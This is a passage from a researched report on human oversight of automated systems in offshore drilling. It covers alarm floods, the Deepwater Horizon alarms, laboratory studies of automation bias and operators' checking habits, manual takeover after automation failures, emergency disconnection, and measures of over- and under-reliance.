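There are few measurements of how well alarm suppression works. The Ocean Energy Safety Institute describes initial tests of an offshore system that suppressed 94% of the alarms in a flood, and workers confirmed that they had not needed the suppressed information. At that rate, a flood of 1,000 alarms a minute would still leave 60 a minute. The workers were also judging particular test cases, which cannot show that the system would never hide an alarm they needed in an unfamiliar emergency.

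In a refining study by Adhitya and colleagues that the institute also reviews, operators with an early-warning system noticed problems sooner than those without it, but were no better at identifying the kind of problem. Beebe and colleagues found that alarms that adjust to the state of the plant were significantly fewer and more informative. These results concern how many alarms there are and how soon people notice them, but a company also needs to know whether operators then do the right thing. The institute found no substantial studies confirming that alarm systems give control-room operators the information they need, when they need it and in a form they can easily understand.

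Allendoerfer and colleagues recommended two changes that would keep more of the information. An alert could become more conspicuous as the danger gets closer, and a controller could silence it temporarily, as long as it came back if the situation got worse. A kick alarm could work similarly, with a quiet notice at a low threshold and a loud alarm at a high one. In the invented example, the quiet notice would catch 95% of kicks, and more than a third of the loud alarms would be true. The driller would still have to look at the quiet notices, and only about 2% of them would be true, but they would interrupt less.

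### Deepwater Horizon

Official investigations of the Deepwater Horizon disaster describe several failures that night, and distrust of alarms explains only some of them. People often cite the disaster as an example of failed alarms, and Raza and colleagues call it an excellent example of alarm deficiencies.

The first was a misread test. Before replacing the heavy mud with lighter seawater, the crew had to find out whether the cement at the bottom of the well would hold back the oil and gas. They reduced the pressure in the well, closed it and watched. The pressure should have stayed low if the well was sealed, but it rose in the drill pipe to about 1,400 pounds per square inch. The crew then watched a separate line, the kill line, saw no flow from it and accepted the test. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill concluded that the pressure in the drill pipe showed the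 well was not sealed.

BP's representatives on the rig said that the toolpusher explained the pressure as a "bladder effect", caused by heavy mud above the closed blowout preventer. The toolpusher died in the explosion, so investigators never heard his account, and it remains unclear how firmly each person believed the explanation. No alarm was involved. According to the Ocean Energy Safety Institute, crew members noticed some of the signs but misread them because they expected the well to be stable.

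The kick was also hard to see. Shortly after 9 p.m., the pressure in the drill pipe began to rise slowly even though the pumps were running at a steady rate. The crew was also moving fluid between tanks, and it later sent returning fluid overboard, bypassing one of the flow meters. This made it difficult to compare what went into the well with what came out, which is the basic check for a kick. According to the National Commission, the monitoring depended on the right person looking at the right data at the right time, and more sophisticated automatic alarms could have helped. The crew missed the kick more because of divided attention and missing alarms than because it had learned to ignore alarms.

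Raza and colleagues describe a similar delay in a 2013 loss of well control in the South Timbalier area of the Gulf of Mexico. Investigators found that the rig-floor crew recognised the problem too late to begin the emergency procedure on time.

The general alarm on Deepwater Horizon is an example of distrust. It was supposed to warn everyone aboard of fire or dangerous gas, but Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told federal investigators that it was set to "inhibited". The sensors still worked and sent warnings to the control panels, but the alarm did not sound across the rig unless somebody activated it. Williams said that managers did not want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning. Transocean, which owned the rig, disputed that this was a safety failing. It said that the setting was deliberate, followed maritime practice, and let the bridge crew assess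 a warning before alerting everybody.

The two accounts agree about the setting and largely agree that its purpose was to spare people unnecessary alarms, but they disagree about whether that was reasonable. If false alarms are frequent and the bridge crew is alert, a human check might preserve the alarm's credibility, but it also adds a step when the crew is busiest. The crew of a small fishing boat made a cruder version of the same choice. *A Framework for Selecting and Assessing Wearable Sensors* reports that three fishermen drowned off Scotland in 2016 after the crew had switched off a flooding alarm because false alarms kept waking them.

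On Deepwater Horizon, many gas warnings appeared on the bridge almost at once as gas spread over the rig, but the crew there sounded the general alarm only after the explosions had begun. The drill crew had also acted late, closing part of the blowout preventer when mud was already flowing onto the rig floor. It then sent the flow to an onboard separator that could not handle so much gas, although it could have diverted the flow over the side. An earlier general alarm would not have stopped the blowout, but it might have given some people time to leave the most dangerous areas.

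## Whether operators carry out required checks

A company that does not fully trust its software can require operators to check the output. A driller might have to compare a kick warning with the mud tank levels, or confirm a calculated speed limit before tripping pipe. The rule protects the well only if the driller does the check and notices when the readings don't match the software's output. Psychologists in Berlin have tested both steps in a series of experiments with engineering students and a simulated spacecraft.

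### Checking a diagnosis

The simulation, AutoCAMS, represents a spacecraft's life-support system. Five automatic subsystems control the oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity in the cabin. When a fault occurs, such as a leaking valve or a defective sensor, an automated aid raises an alarm and gives a diagnosis. The operator then orders a repair, which takes a minute and works only if the diagnosis is right. Meanwhile, the operator has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appears.

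The students first learned to diagnose the faults by hand, so they knew how to check the aid. Each fault has its own pattern of tank levels, flow rates and trends. These readings stay hidden until the operator clicks on them and disappear again after ten seconds. The computer's log therefore shows which readings a person opened before accepting a diagnosis. The researchers worked out beforehand which readings each diagnosis required, and measured complacency as the share left unchecked:

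Complacency = 1 − (required readings opened ÷ required readings)

Someone who opens three of four required readings scores 0.25. The measure partly answers Moray and Inagaki's objection, because its standard for checking does not depend on whether the operator caught the failure.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used this approach in a 2008 experiment with 24 people. Those who encountered rare errors by the aid during training were later less complacent. They skipped significantly fewer checks than the others, but they still skipped some. After a period of working properly, the aid gave everyone a wrong diagnosis. According to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 21% of the participants followed it. These participants had generally tended to accept the aid's diagnoses without verifying them properly, and only a minority of those who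 checked everything made the mistake.

### Which errors to include in training

The aid both detects and diagnoses faults. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether experiencing a failure of one function makes people check the other. The researchers warned all participants that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, the aid's diagnoses were always right, but for about half the participants it failed to detect two of the ten faults.

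In the main session, 23 people supervised the system for 100 minutes. While the aid was silent, those who had experienced missed faults in training looked at about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for those who had only received the warning. When the aid first missed a fault in this session, 18% of the first group failed to notice in time, compared with 80% of the second. At the second miss, the figures were 18% and 22%, so the second group had learned from one real miss roughly what the first had learned in training. A drilling crew would be much better off learning this in training, because the first kick the aid misses could be serious.

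The training did not make participants check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis, and when the aid gave a wrong one, 74% of the participants followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper found the reverse pattern. Wrong diagnoses in training made people check later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not make them look at the system more when the aid was silent.

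The students therefore trusted each function separately, which Lee and See call functional specificity, so training has to include errors in every function the operator is supposed to check. A driller who has practised with automation that misses kicks may watch the mud tanks carefully and still accept a wrong tripping limit.

### Opening the readings without taking them in

In the study with missed faults, about a fifth of the people who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it. Manzey and colleagues examined this more closely in two larger experiments.

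The first study had 56 participants. Fourteen worked without a fault-diagnosis aid, and the other 42 used one of three versions. The simplest only diagnosed the fault, the second also recommended what to do, and the third carried out the whole repair once the operator had confirmed the diagnosis. The aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly and then got one wrong. Of the 42 people with the aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 without it diagnosed the same fault correctly. The differences between the three versions were not significant.

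Eleven of the 18 had opened all the necessary readings. According to the log, people who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, presumably because something did not fit, while people who missed it spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues suspected that those who missed it were still going through the routine of checking but had stopped paying attention to what they saw.

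In the second experiment, with 88 people, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each person had accepted or rejected the aid's final diagnosis, which was wrong, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven people followed the wrong advice. Six of them had left out part of the check. The other five had opened everything the check required, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but could give no clear reason for accepting its advice. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, had reported the same experiment in a shorter form two years earlier.

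The researchers call the most surprising of these errors "looking-but-not-seeing". The evidence for it comes from only four people in this experiment, who answered from memory, so some may have read the value correctly and then misremembered it. But only four of the 77 people who rejected the wrong diagnosis had trouble recalling the readings, so memory alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

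These results limit what a company can learn from a record of completed checks. In the first experiment, 11 people opened all the necessary readings and still missed the error. If all 24 people who caught it also opened every necessary reading, 11 of the 35 complete checks (31%) ended with the operator accepting wrong advice. If some of the 24 skipped a reading, the share was higher. The same calculation for the second experiment gives at least 6%. This figure is lower partly because half of the people in that experiment had already seen the aid fail during training.

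A missing check is more informative than a completed one. In the study with missed faults, people who later followed the wrong diagnosis had opened 49% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, while those who caught the error had opened 89%. Blank entries in a log give an auditor good reason to worry, but a full log is weak evidence that anybody was overseeing the software. A tick on a paper checklist is weaker still, since it does not prove that the person opened the reading. Asking the driller to write down the value would help with the kind of error the three students made, although someone can copy a number without comparing it with the software's conclusion.

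Sarter and Schroeder's 2001 study of pilots, which Manzey and colleagues review, suggests that experience is not enough to protect operators from following wrong advice, though students working for a day or two on an unfamiliar task might be more easily led. The pilots had to deal with ice on the wings or tail in a simulator. An aid improved their decisions when it was right, but when it was wrong they did worse than with no aid, mainly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The harm was greater when the aid recommended an action as well as identifying the type of icing.

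The aids were still useful overall. In the first Berlin experiment, people with an aid diagnosed nearly all of the 18 ordinary faults correctly, while those without one got about 91% right. The 42 people with an aid were right about 98% of the time even when the fault that 18 of them got wrong is included. Whether that improves safety depends on how much damage the remaining errors do.

### Accountability and a second person

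Holding people responsible for the result is a common way to make them check more carefully. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues tested this approach in the 1990s, after identifying automation bias. They distinguish two errors this bias can cause. An omission error is failing to respond to a problem because the automation did not flag it, and a commission error is following the automation's wrong advice.

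*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) examined accountability as a remedy in two groups of people, and considered whether participants saw themselves as accountable. In *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues), airline pilots flew simulated flights on which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference to their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it, and made fewer errors. The researchers made this comparison after the experiment, so it doesn't show that feeling accountable caused the checking. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check the automation, and pilots who have just flown well may find it easier to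 say that they felt responsible.

In another experiment, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that imposed accountability reduced students' errors when it covered their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins cites this experiment in a thesis as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but adds that there is surprisingly little research on accountability in work with automation.

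The two results are compatible. Professional pilots already answer for their flights, so an experimenter's instruction may add little, whereas students in a laboratory start with no such responsibility. Drillers are more like the pilots, so what managers measure may matter more for them. The targets on Transocean Enabler made the crew accountable largely for speed.

In another experiment from 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation had not flagged and to follow its wrong directions. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* also concludes that automation bias affects both teams and individuals.

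One likely reason is that both people see the same advice. Suppose each person misses 20% of the automation's errors. If their mistakes were independent, they would both miss only 4%. But if the second person also misses 80% of the errors the first missed, because both relied on the same display, the pair misses 16%. Each may also check less thoroughly because the other is there. An assistant driller who reads the software's conclusion before looking at the well is therefore much less likely to catch an error than one who first judges the well from the raw readings. The crew experiment did not test having the second person judge the raw readings first.

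### Whether better-calibrated operators check more

The Berlin experiments give some support to the idea that operators with an accurate view of the software will follow the rules for checking it. People who had seen the aid fail trusted it less at first and checked it more. In the second experiment, two of the 44 people who had seen an early wrong diagnosis followed a wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen an early one.

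Trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but checking did not fall as trust recovered. Participants who experienced the early failure opened 97% of the necessary readings throughout, compared with 92% in the group that did not. Their distrust seems to have produced a habit of checking that outlasted it, at least for the two hours of the session.

The experiment also did not show that the group that checked more had better-calibrated trust. The researchers asked people to rate their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale, but could not determine which rating matched the aid's reliability. The group that checked more reported lower trust, which may have been more or less accurate. An operator who trusts a reliable system too little may still carry out every required check.

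Accurate trust can reduce compliance with required checks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software is wrong once in 100 times, a check catches 80% of its errors, and each check takes one minute. A check then catches an error 0.8% of the time, so it is worthwhile only if the average error would delay work by more than 125 minutes. A driller who knows the software's exact reliability but thinks most errors delay work by half an hour will conclude that the rule wastes time. The company may still be right to insist on the checks if a few of those errors could cause a blowout. To comply, the driller would also need to know how bad the failures can be and have time for the checks.

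Manzey and colleagues' results also show the effect of the effort of checking separately from trust, because the same people used the same aid for easy and difficult faults. Participants carried out 97.6% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough to verify a diagnosis, and 93.1% when they needed three or four. The figure fell to 91.1% for the most difficult faults, which required them to take control actions and watch the effect. People whose aid did the whole repair for them tended to leave out these extra actions. The drop is small, but the students had few other duties and had received an explicit warning to check. It might be larger on a rig, where the actions needed for verification can interrupt drilling.

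The chance to save time also seems to lead operators to skip checks. People with the most automated aid needed about 21 seconds to order a correct repair, compared with about 28 for the others, although all three versions gave the same diagnosis. They could finish sooner by confirming it quickly. In an earlier study by Lorenz and colleagues, with much the same task, the most automated aid waited for a fixed period before acting so that the operator could veto the action. Agreeing quickly saved no time there, and people spent longer cross-checking the diagnosis. These were separate experiments, and large practice effects make the earlier one hard to interpret, but a fixed pause may be a simple way to remove one reason for skipping a check.

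Surprisingly, tiredness did not reduce checking when the Berlin laboratory repeated the task with students who had been awake for more than 20 hours. They opened 97% of the necessary readings at night, compared with 92% by day. One of the 16 people who met their first wrong diagnosis at night followed it, while seven of the 16 who met theirs during the day did. The tired students apparently compensated by being more careful, but they responded more slowly in a secondary task. It is unclear whether a driller could keep this up through two weeks of night shifts.

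In all these experiments, people knew what they had to check, but the Askepott crew's written instructions for Novos did not specify what to monitor once it was running. A driller who omits a check that nobody has described may trust the software too much, or may not know that the check exists. Even if his trust were more accurate, he would still need to learn which readings to compare.

Recent research on AI also separates trust from reliance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) focuses on language models, whose fluent, confident wording can make errors hard to spot. In one example it cites, lawyers submitted a court brief with six citations to nonexistent cases. The lawyers could have looked the cases up, so their mistake resembles the incomplete checks in Berlin more than a failure to notice what they were looking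 at.

Control rooms are harder to study. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, designed a way to test how power-grid operators use a neural network's advice when equipment might fail. The method combines heart-rate measurements, computer logs, questionnaires and an interview. They report insights from one pilot participant, which is enough to try out the method but too few to generalize from. They also found it difficult to define a correct answer, because operators can often solve the same problem in several ways. Similarly, a driller who rejects sound advice from software may still make a right decision.

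Larger studies exist for other kinds of work, such as the European Commission's *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a case study of people overseeing AI advice on lending and hiring. But unlike a loan application, a well can get worse while someone verifies a warning.

There is very little direct evidence from drilling. None of the experiments described here involved drillers or a well, and the Norwegian audits and interviews did not measure how often drillers verify the software's output. Researchers could gather this evidence fairly easily in a drilling simulator. They could let the software work correctly for several sessions, then introduce a wrong tripping limit or a false explanation for a rise in the mud tank level. They would need to record which readings the drillers looked at, then stop the simulation and ask what those readings were.

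## Taking manual control when automation fails

An operator who notices that automation has failed still has to bring the process back under control by hand. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains why automation makes this harder. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave people the rest, including taking over when the automation fails. But an operator who no longer runs the process every day gets less practice, so is likely to be less skilled, and has a poorer picture of its current state than one who has been controlling it by hand. Something has usually gone wrong with the process by the time the operator takes over, so controlling it requires more skill than usual.

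### Lost practice

The loss of practice gets worse as the automation improves. Suppose a driller works 120 shifts a year and has to take over from automatic tripping in difficult conditions once every 60 shifts, or twice a year. If a new version of the software fails a twentieth as often, he will practise such a takeover only once in ten years. The new version may still be safer. If he used to mishandle 2% of takeovers, he would have to mishandle more than 40% of them before accidents became more common. Bainbridge's argument therefore gives little reason to keep drilling by hand, but it strongly supports practising takeovers away from live wells.

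Kvalo, Duarte and Laird (2024), who work for the drilling company Stasis Drilling Solutions, recommend simulator training for drilling crews in *Human in the Loop*, their paper on managed pressure drilling (MPD). They want something similar to the simulator exercises that airline pilots must complete within a set period, using both automatic and manual control. They also warn that people who learn the job on an automated rig may never thoroughly understand how the system works. They give no measurements of how quickly drillers lose skills, so a company could not use their work to decide how often crews should train.

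Knowledge of the process can fade as well. Ottermo and colleagues note that the models used in drilling are often too complex for users to follow every calculation, and that they would often gain nothing by doing so. But users need a mental model of the process that is good enough to let them intervene. A driller doesn't have to know how the software calculates a pressure limit, for example, but has to know roughly what pressure the well needs and which readings would show that the pressure is wrong.

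### Mærsk Gallant and the faulty gauge

In the Mærsk Gallant incident, a failed sensor made the automatic MPD valve open too far. Ottermo and colleagues give no pressures or times for the incident, but the physics of MPD helps explain why such a failure can be hard to understand and correct.

While the pumps are running, three things add up to the pressure at the bottom of the well:

Bottom pressure = weight of the mud column + friction of the moving mud + pressure held by the valve

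In a hypothetical well, the weight of the mud column contributes 440 bar to the bottom pressure, friction adds 15 and the valve adds 20, for a total of 475 bar. The pore pressure is 465 bar, so the well is under control with 10 bar to spare. The sensor at the valve then starts to read 15 bar too high. The software is set to hold 20 bar, but the reading is now 35, so it opens the valve until the reading returns to 20. The real pressure at the valve is then 5 bar and the bottom pressure is 460, so formation fluid can flow in. The driller's screen still shows the valve pressure on target. If the sensor had instead frozen at a high reading, opening the valve would not have lowered the reading, and the software could have kept opening it.

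If the driller did a flow check, stopping the pumps would remove the friction and lower the bottomhole pressure by another 15 bar, unless somebody closed the MPD valve far enough to compensate. Switching the valve to manual control would not help if he kept relying on the same gauge. He first has to realise that the gauge is wrong, using evidence that doesn't depend on it, such as a rising mud tank level or the pressure measured at the blowout preventer. If he cannot work this out in time, he can close the blowout preventer to hold the pressure instead of the MPD valve.

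A flow meter caused similar confusion in one of the incidents that Kvalo and colleagues describe. The system accepted readings between 0 and 3,000 gallons a minute and treated anything higher as bad data, so when the well flowed faster than that, it reported a flow of zero. The people on the rig concluded that the valve was blocked and no mud was coming out, which delayed the increase in pressure that would have countered the flow. Their reasoning was sensible given a reading of zero. If the screen had shown that the reading was invalid, they would have had more reason to look for other evidence.

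In other incidents, the crew had good evidence and explained it away. One crew attributed an increase in returning mud to the flushing of two lines connected to the blowout preventer. The extra flow came from the rock, and the crew shut the well in late. Another crew saw the outflow decreasing and concluded that the well was static, although the mud tanks had gained 153 barrels, or about 24,000 litres. The crew then had to pump in heavier mud, in a full kill operation, to bring the well back under control. Kvalo and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. This is plausible, but confirmation bias is easy to diagnose once everybody knows which explanation was right.

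The incidents come from reports by the International Association of Oil and Gas Producers, which counts human factors among the causes of 71% of well-control incidents. Kvalo and colleagues argue that human factors were involved in all of them, because somebody was responsible for every poor procedure or failed barrier. A figure based on such a broad definition is of little use for estimating how often a takeover went wrong. The cases also don't show how often crews took over successfully, because a successful takeover would rarely lead to an incident report.

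### Two people sharing one well

MPD usually adds a second operator, who manages the pressure while the driller runs the rest of the rig. Before stopping the pumps to connect a new length of pipe, the driller calls out "pumps off" and waits for the MPD operator to repeat it. Kvalo and colleagues think an experienced driller may follow this routine so automatically that he keeps slowing the pumps even if the MPD operator answers "hold". The two may also have set up their screens differently. In one example, the screens display the same kinds of flow curves in different colours and layouts, with one showing a loss of mud and the others a gain.

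A failure complicates the division of work between the driller and the managed pressure drilling (MPD) operator. *The Influence of Automation on Human Error in Managed Pressure Drilling* (2014), a Norwegian master's thesis, examines an MPD system developed by Halliburton. In normal drilling, software controls the valve and the pump that maintains pressure at the surface. If the well starts losing mud into the rock, people control both manually, and the driller and the MPD operator pass tasks back and forth. A mistake by either could leave too little mud in the well. The weight of the mud column would then fall, which could turn the loss into a kick and, if nobody closed the blowout preventer, into a blowout.

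The thesis found no clear instruction on when to close the blowout preventer, though its author had limited time and information to confirm this. Its findings are also predictions from a task analysis, and the system is more than a decade old. But the arrangement is a good example of Bainbridge's problem, because people get control of the valve back just when the well becomes difficult to control. On the two rigs that Norway's regulator audited, the companies had not properly assessed the risks of changing mode.

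The thesis nevertheless recommends keeping a similar arrangement, in which software runs normal drilling and operators can intervene to varying degrees when something goes wrong. MPD equipment adjusts pressure more precisely than older methods and can make some incidents easier to handle. Ottermo and colleagues likewise caution that conventional drilling close to the limits of the equipment can often be more dangerous than using models and automation. Kvalo and colleagues propose that the driller and MPD operator work like a pilot and co-pilot, each announcing every action and waiting for the other to confirm it. This could prevent misunderstandings about who is doing what, but it would help less with a faulty gauge, because both may be relying on it.

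### When a floating rig leaves its position

Operators have the least time to take over when a floating rig loses its position. Many floating rigs have no anchors and use dynamic positioning (DP), in which a computer combines data from position, wind and motion sensors to control the thrusters that hold the rig over the well. A long pipe called the riser connects the rig to the blowout preventer on the seabed. If the rig moves too far, it can damage the riser and the well.

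In a drift-off, the thrusters are too weak to resist the wind and waves, or have lost power. In a drive-off, a fault in the DP system makes the thrusters push the rig away from the well. The last defence in both cases is an emergency disconnection, which closes the well, cuts any pipe inside the blowout preventer and releases the riser. Crews set a yellow limit, at which they stop work and prepare to disconnect, and a red limit, at which they disconnect.

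The Petro-HRA guideline, a Norwegian method for analysing human error in the petroleum industry, works through an imaginary drive-off scenario developed with dynamic positioning (DP) operators. The operator takes ten seconds to detect the movement and five more to recognise it as a drive-off. He then stops the thrusters and starts the disconnection, which takes about 30 seconds but may take about 40 in shallow water.

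A simple calculation shows how early he has to act. If the rig starts from rest and accelerates steadily at a, it covers a distance d in the time:

t = √(2d/a)

Suppose that a is 0.02 metres per second squared and that the riser must be free before the rig has moved 40 metres. The rig moves that far in 63 seconds. If disconnection takes 40 seconds, somebody has to start it within 23 seconds, when the rig has moved only about five metres. The operator in the guideline would have used 15 of those seconds on detection and diagnosis, leaving eight to decide and press the button. In water four times as deep, the rig could move about four times as far for the same riser angle. That would take 126 seconds, and the operator would have about 71 seconds to decide instead of eight.

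With so little time, operators may have to act before they know what caused the problem. *Characteristics of Dynamic Positioning Operators' Situation Awareness and Decision Making* (Øvergård, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 13 experienced DP operators about 24 critical incidents on various kinds of vessel. The causes included weather, power problems, human error and faulty position sensors. The operators expected the incident in only five cases and correctly identified its cause at the time in ten. But in 19 cases they realised there was a problem before it became critical, including nine in which they did not know the cause.

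Øvergård and colleagues studied only incidents in which operators prevented an accident, so their interviews cannot show how often an operator who does not know the cause of a problem fails to recover. The operators may also have misremembered how well they understood the situation. The interviews do show that a full diagnosis is not always necessary, since an operator can close a gangway or stop the vessel drifting without knowing why it moved. This is harder in managed pressure drilling, where the right response to a blocked valve can be the wrong one for a kick.

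Operators' skill and understanding are of little use if the equipment has no power. BSEE (2025), the US offshore safety regulator, investigated a blackout on the drillship Noble Stanley Lafosse in the Gulf of Mexico. At 16:43 on 28 March 2025, while the ship was connected to a well, alarms sounded for a port engine room shutdown and a ship-wide blackout. The ship drifted off its position. The crew restarted the first generator after about 29 minutes, the first thruster after 61, and had all six thrusters working after 84. For the first hour, they had no thrusters and so could not hold the ship in position in either automatic or manual mode.

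### Which decisions to automate

Once an emergency disconnection starts, software runs the whole sequence because nobody could carry out its 15 or more steps by hand in time. On many rigs, the driller or DP operator decides when to start it, but on others the DP software can start it when the rig's registered position crosses the red limit.

There is a good case for automating the decision to disconnect the rig from the well. The decision can depend on a single measurement, and a delay of a few seconds matters. Operators also know that disconnecting is expensive, because the crew must later retrieve the cut pipe and reconnect to the well, so they may wait in the hope that the rig will move back into position. *Safety of dynamic positioning operations on mobile offshore drilling units* (Chen, Moan and Verhoeven, 2008) recommended that companies consider automatic disconnection where there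 is little room for error, such as in shallow water or over a fragile wellhead.

The automatic disconnection software relies on the rig's registered position. If that position is wrong or late, the rig can pass the red limit without triggering a disconnection, and the same bad data might have caused the drive-off. Some equipment, such as casing, is also too strong for the blowout preventer to cut, so disconnecting while it is inside the preventer may not seal the well. Operators therefore need a way to disconnect manually, an independent check on the rig's position, and training in situations the software cannot handle.

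Unnecessary disconnections are a danger too. Broyde, Falk and Arntzen (2017), in *Autonomous Security System Specification within Oil and Gas Industry for Offshore Vessel*, found 73 emergency disconnections in two incident databases and concluded that many were unnecessary and due to human error. Automation could prevent some of these, but a false position reading could cause it to disconnect unnecessarily.

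Decisions made hours before an emergency may matter more than those made during it. If the weather is getting worse, the crew can stop work and disconnect in a planned way, which is safer than waiting for an emergency. That choice depends on the forecast, the state of the well and the equipment inside it. Software could calculate how the situation is likely to develop and leave the decision to the crew, who would have time to question the calculation. The software would decide on its own only in an emergency, when people are too slow to do so.

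### Does more automation make failures worse?

Bainbridge's argument suggests that operators will cope worse with a failure if the system has been doing more of the sensing, deciding and acting for them, which researchers call a higher degree of automation. Vatn, Johnsen and Saghafian warn in *Challenges and emerging practices in design of automation* that operators' situation awareness may fall as designers add automation.

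Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined the results of many experiments in a meta-analysis, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They found that more automation helped people with routine work but hurt their performance after the automation failed. Jamieson and Skraaning looked for the same trade-off in nuclear control rooms and reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) that they had not found it.

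The two results come from different kinds of research. In a typical laboratory experiment, people do a simplified task and little changes except the degree of automation, so any effect is relatively easy to detect. Nuclear operators work in trained crews, with procedures and many other instruments to fall back on, which may protect them from the loss of awareness that affects a novice with one screen. But a complex setting also adds variation that can hide a real effect, and few professional operators are available to take part.

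If more automation doubled the share of operators who mishandled a failure, from 20% to 40%, an experiment comparing two separate groups would need about 80 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A much smaller study would probably miss it. In a 2020 reply to Jamieson and Skraaning, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues argued that the pair's nuclear experiment was not a proper test of the trade-off. If they are right, it is still unclear from the nuclear results whether trained operators are protected. The laboratory results don't settle this either, because an effect on novices may be smaller or absent in people who have done the job for years.

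The Berlin spacecraft experiments and the icing study of pilots are of limited help here because they measured whether people followed bad advice. Rejecting bad advice is a different skill from running a process by hand after the automation has stopped.

Which tasks a rig automates may matter more than its overall degree of automation. Automating emergency disconnection doesn't erode a useful manual skill, because people were never fast enough to do it themselves, but automating tripping takes away practice that the driller may later need. Before automating another function, a company should therefore ask whether a person would have to perform it after a failure, and how much time they would have.

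### A safe state before the handover

Safe Mode Management, a method from NORCE, is meant to give operators more time by moving the process into a temporary safe state before they take over. Rodica Mihai, a senior researcher at NORCE, told Havtil that the system does this instead of shutting down abruptly or leaving everything to the operator.

This addresses two of the difficulties of a sudden takeover. The process is less likely to get worse while the driller works out what has happened, and he can start from a stable condition. The DP operators who stabilised their vessels without knowing the cause of the problem give the idea some indirect support.

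A safe state for a well is difficult to define, though. Stopping the pumps removes the friction that was adding to the pressure, and rock cuttings can settle around the string. Keeping the pumps running can make things worse if the well is losing mud. The right choice depends on what is happening underground, which the software may have misjudged. In the example of the faulty valve gauge, a system that held the displayed pressure at 20 bar would be holding the actual pressure at 5 bar, and fluid would keep flowing into the well while the driller studied the screens.

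A safe state therefore depends on detecting bad data as well as on choosing the right settings for the pumps and valves. Mihai notes that systems from different suppliers may use different data and models and reach different conclusions about the same well. Researchers still have to work out how to detect and flag such disagreements automatically. A disagreement about the pressure gives the software a reason to suspect a sensor, but two systems that use the same faulty sensor may agree and both be wrong.

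There is little public evidence that the method helps drillers. Havtil's article describes three "what if" scenarios from the NORCE research but reports no test results. In one, an autonomous system acts on uncertain data, and the driller knows too little about its decisions to step in promptly. In another, an MPD operator has poorer awareness because the basis for the software's decisions is hard to see. In the third, a planning tool based on a language model produces a faulty plan for users who do not understand the tool's limits. These scenarios help designers find possible failures, but they cannot show whether a safe state leads to faster or better takeovers.

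Demonstrations of autonomous drilling, such as the one DigiWells reported, test the handover to a driller only if something goes wrong. A useful trial would include faulty sensors and drillers who had supervised for hours before the failure. It would also have to measure how long drillers need to take control. One minute in a safe state may be enough for a driller who only has to close the blowout preventer, but not for one who has to work out which of several gauges is wrong.

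## Giving operators better information about reliability

A driller who takes over from failing automation may first have to work out which gauge is wrong. This would be easier if the screens already showed which readings were doubtful. Companies can also give operators information before anything fails, such as how often the software is right, how likely it is to be right this time, or why it is about to act. In theory, this should bring operators' trust closer to what the software can do. Testing this requires a measure of calibration, and the most obvious measures can mislead.

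### Counting right and wrong decisions

An automated system's advice may be right or wrong, and the operator may accept or reject it. The table shows the four possible outcomes, with invented figures for two crews that each receive 200 recommendations.

| | Crew accepts | Crew rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right (180 cases) | Correct acceptance: crew A 178, crew B 162 | Under-reliance: crew A 2, crew B 18 |
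| Advice is wrong (20 cases) | Over-reliance: crew A 18, crew B 2 | Correct rejection: crew A 2, crew B 18 |

Two rates follow from the table:

Over-reliance rate = wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice

Under-reliance rate = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice

Crew A has an over-reliance rate of 90% and an under-reliance rate of about 1%, while both of crew B's rates are 10%. Each crew makes 20 mistakes and is right 90% of the time, but most of crew A's mistakes are over-reliance and most of crew B's are under-reliance. The software is also right 90% of the time, so a crew that accepted every recommendation without reading it would have the same accuracy.

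Crew B is much better at telling good advice from bad. If an update made the software right only half the time and each crew kept accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice at its current rates, crew B would still make the right decision in 90% of cases, while crew A would fall to 54%. One kind of mistake may also do more harm than the other. If accepting wrong advice does ten times as much harm as rejecting right advice, crew A's 20 mistakes do nearly five times as much harm as crew B's.

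Researchers can ask operators how reliable they think the software is and compare their estimates with its actual reliability. Everyone in a crew might correctly answer 90%. Their trust would be well calibrated on average, but they would still not know which recommendations to reject.

Many experiments include only one failure, so they cannot produce both rates for each person. In the first Berlin experiment, 18 of the 42 people with an aid followed its single wrong diagnosis. This gives an over-reliance rate of 43% for the group but no rate for any individual. More failures would give more data, but they would also change how much people trusted the aid.

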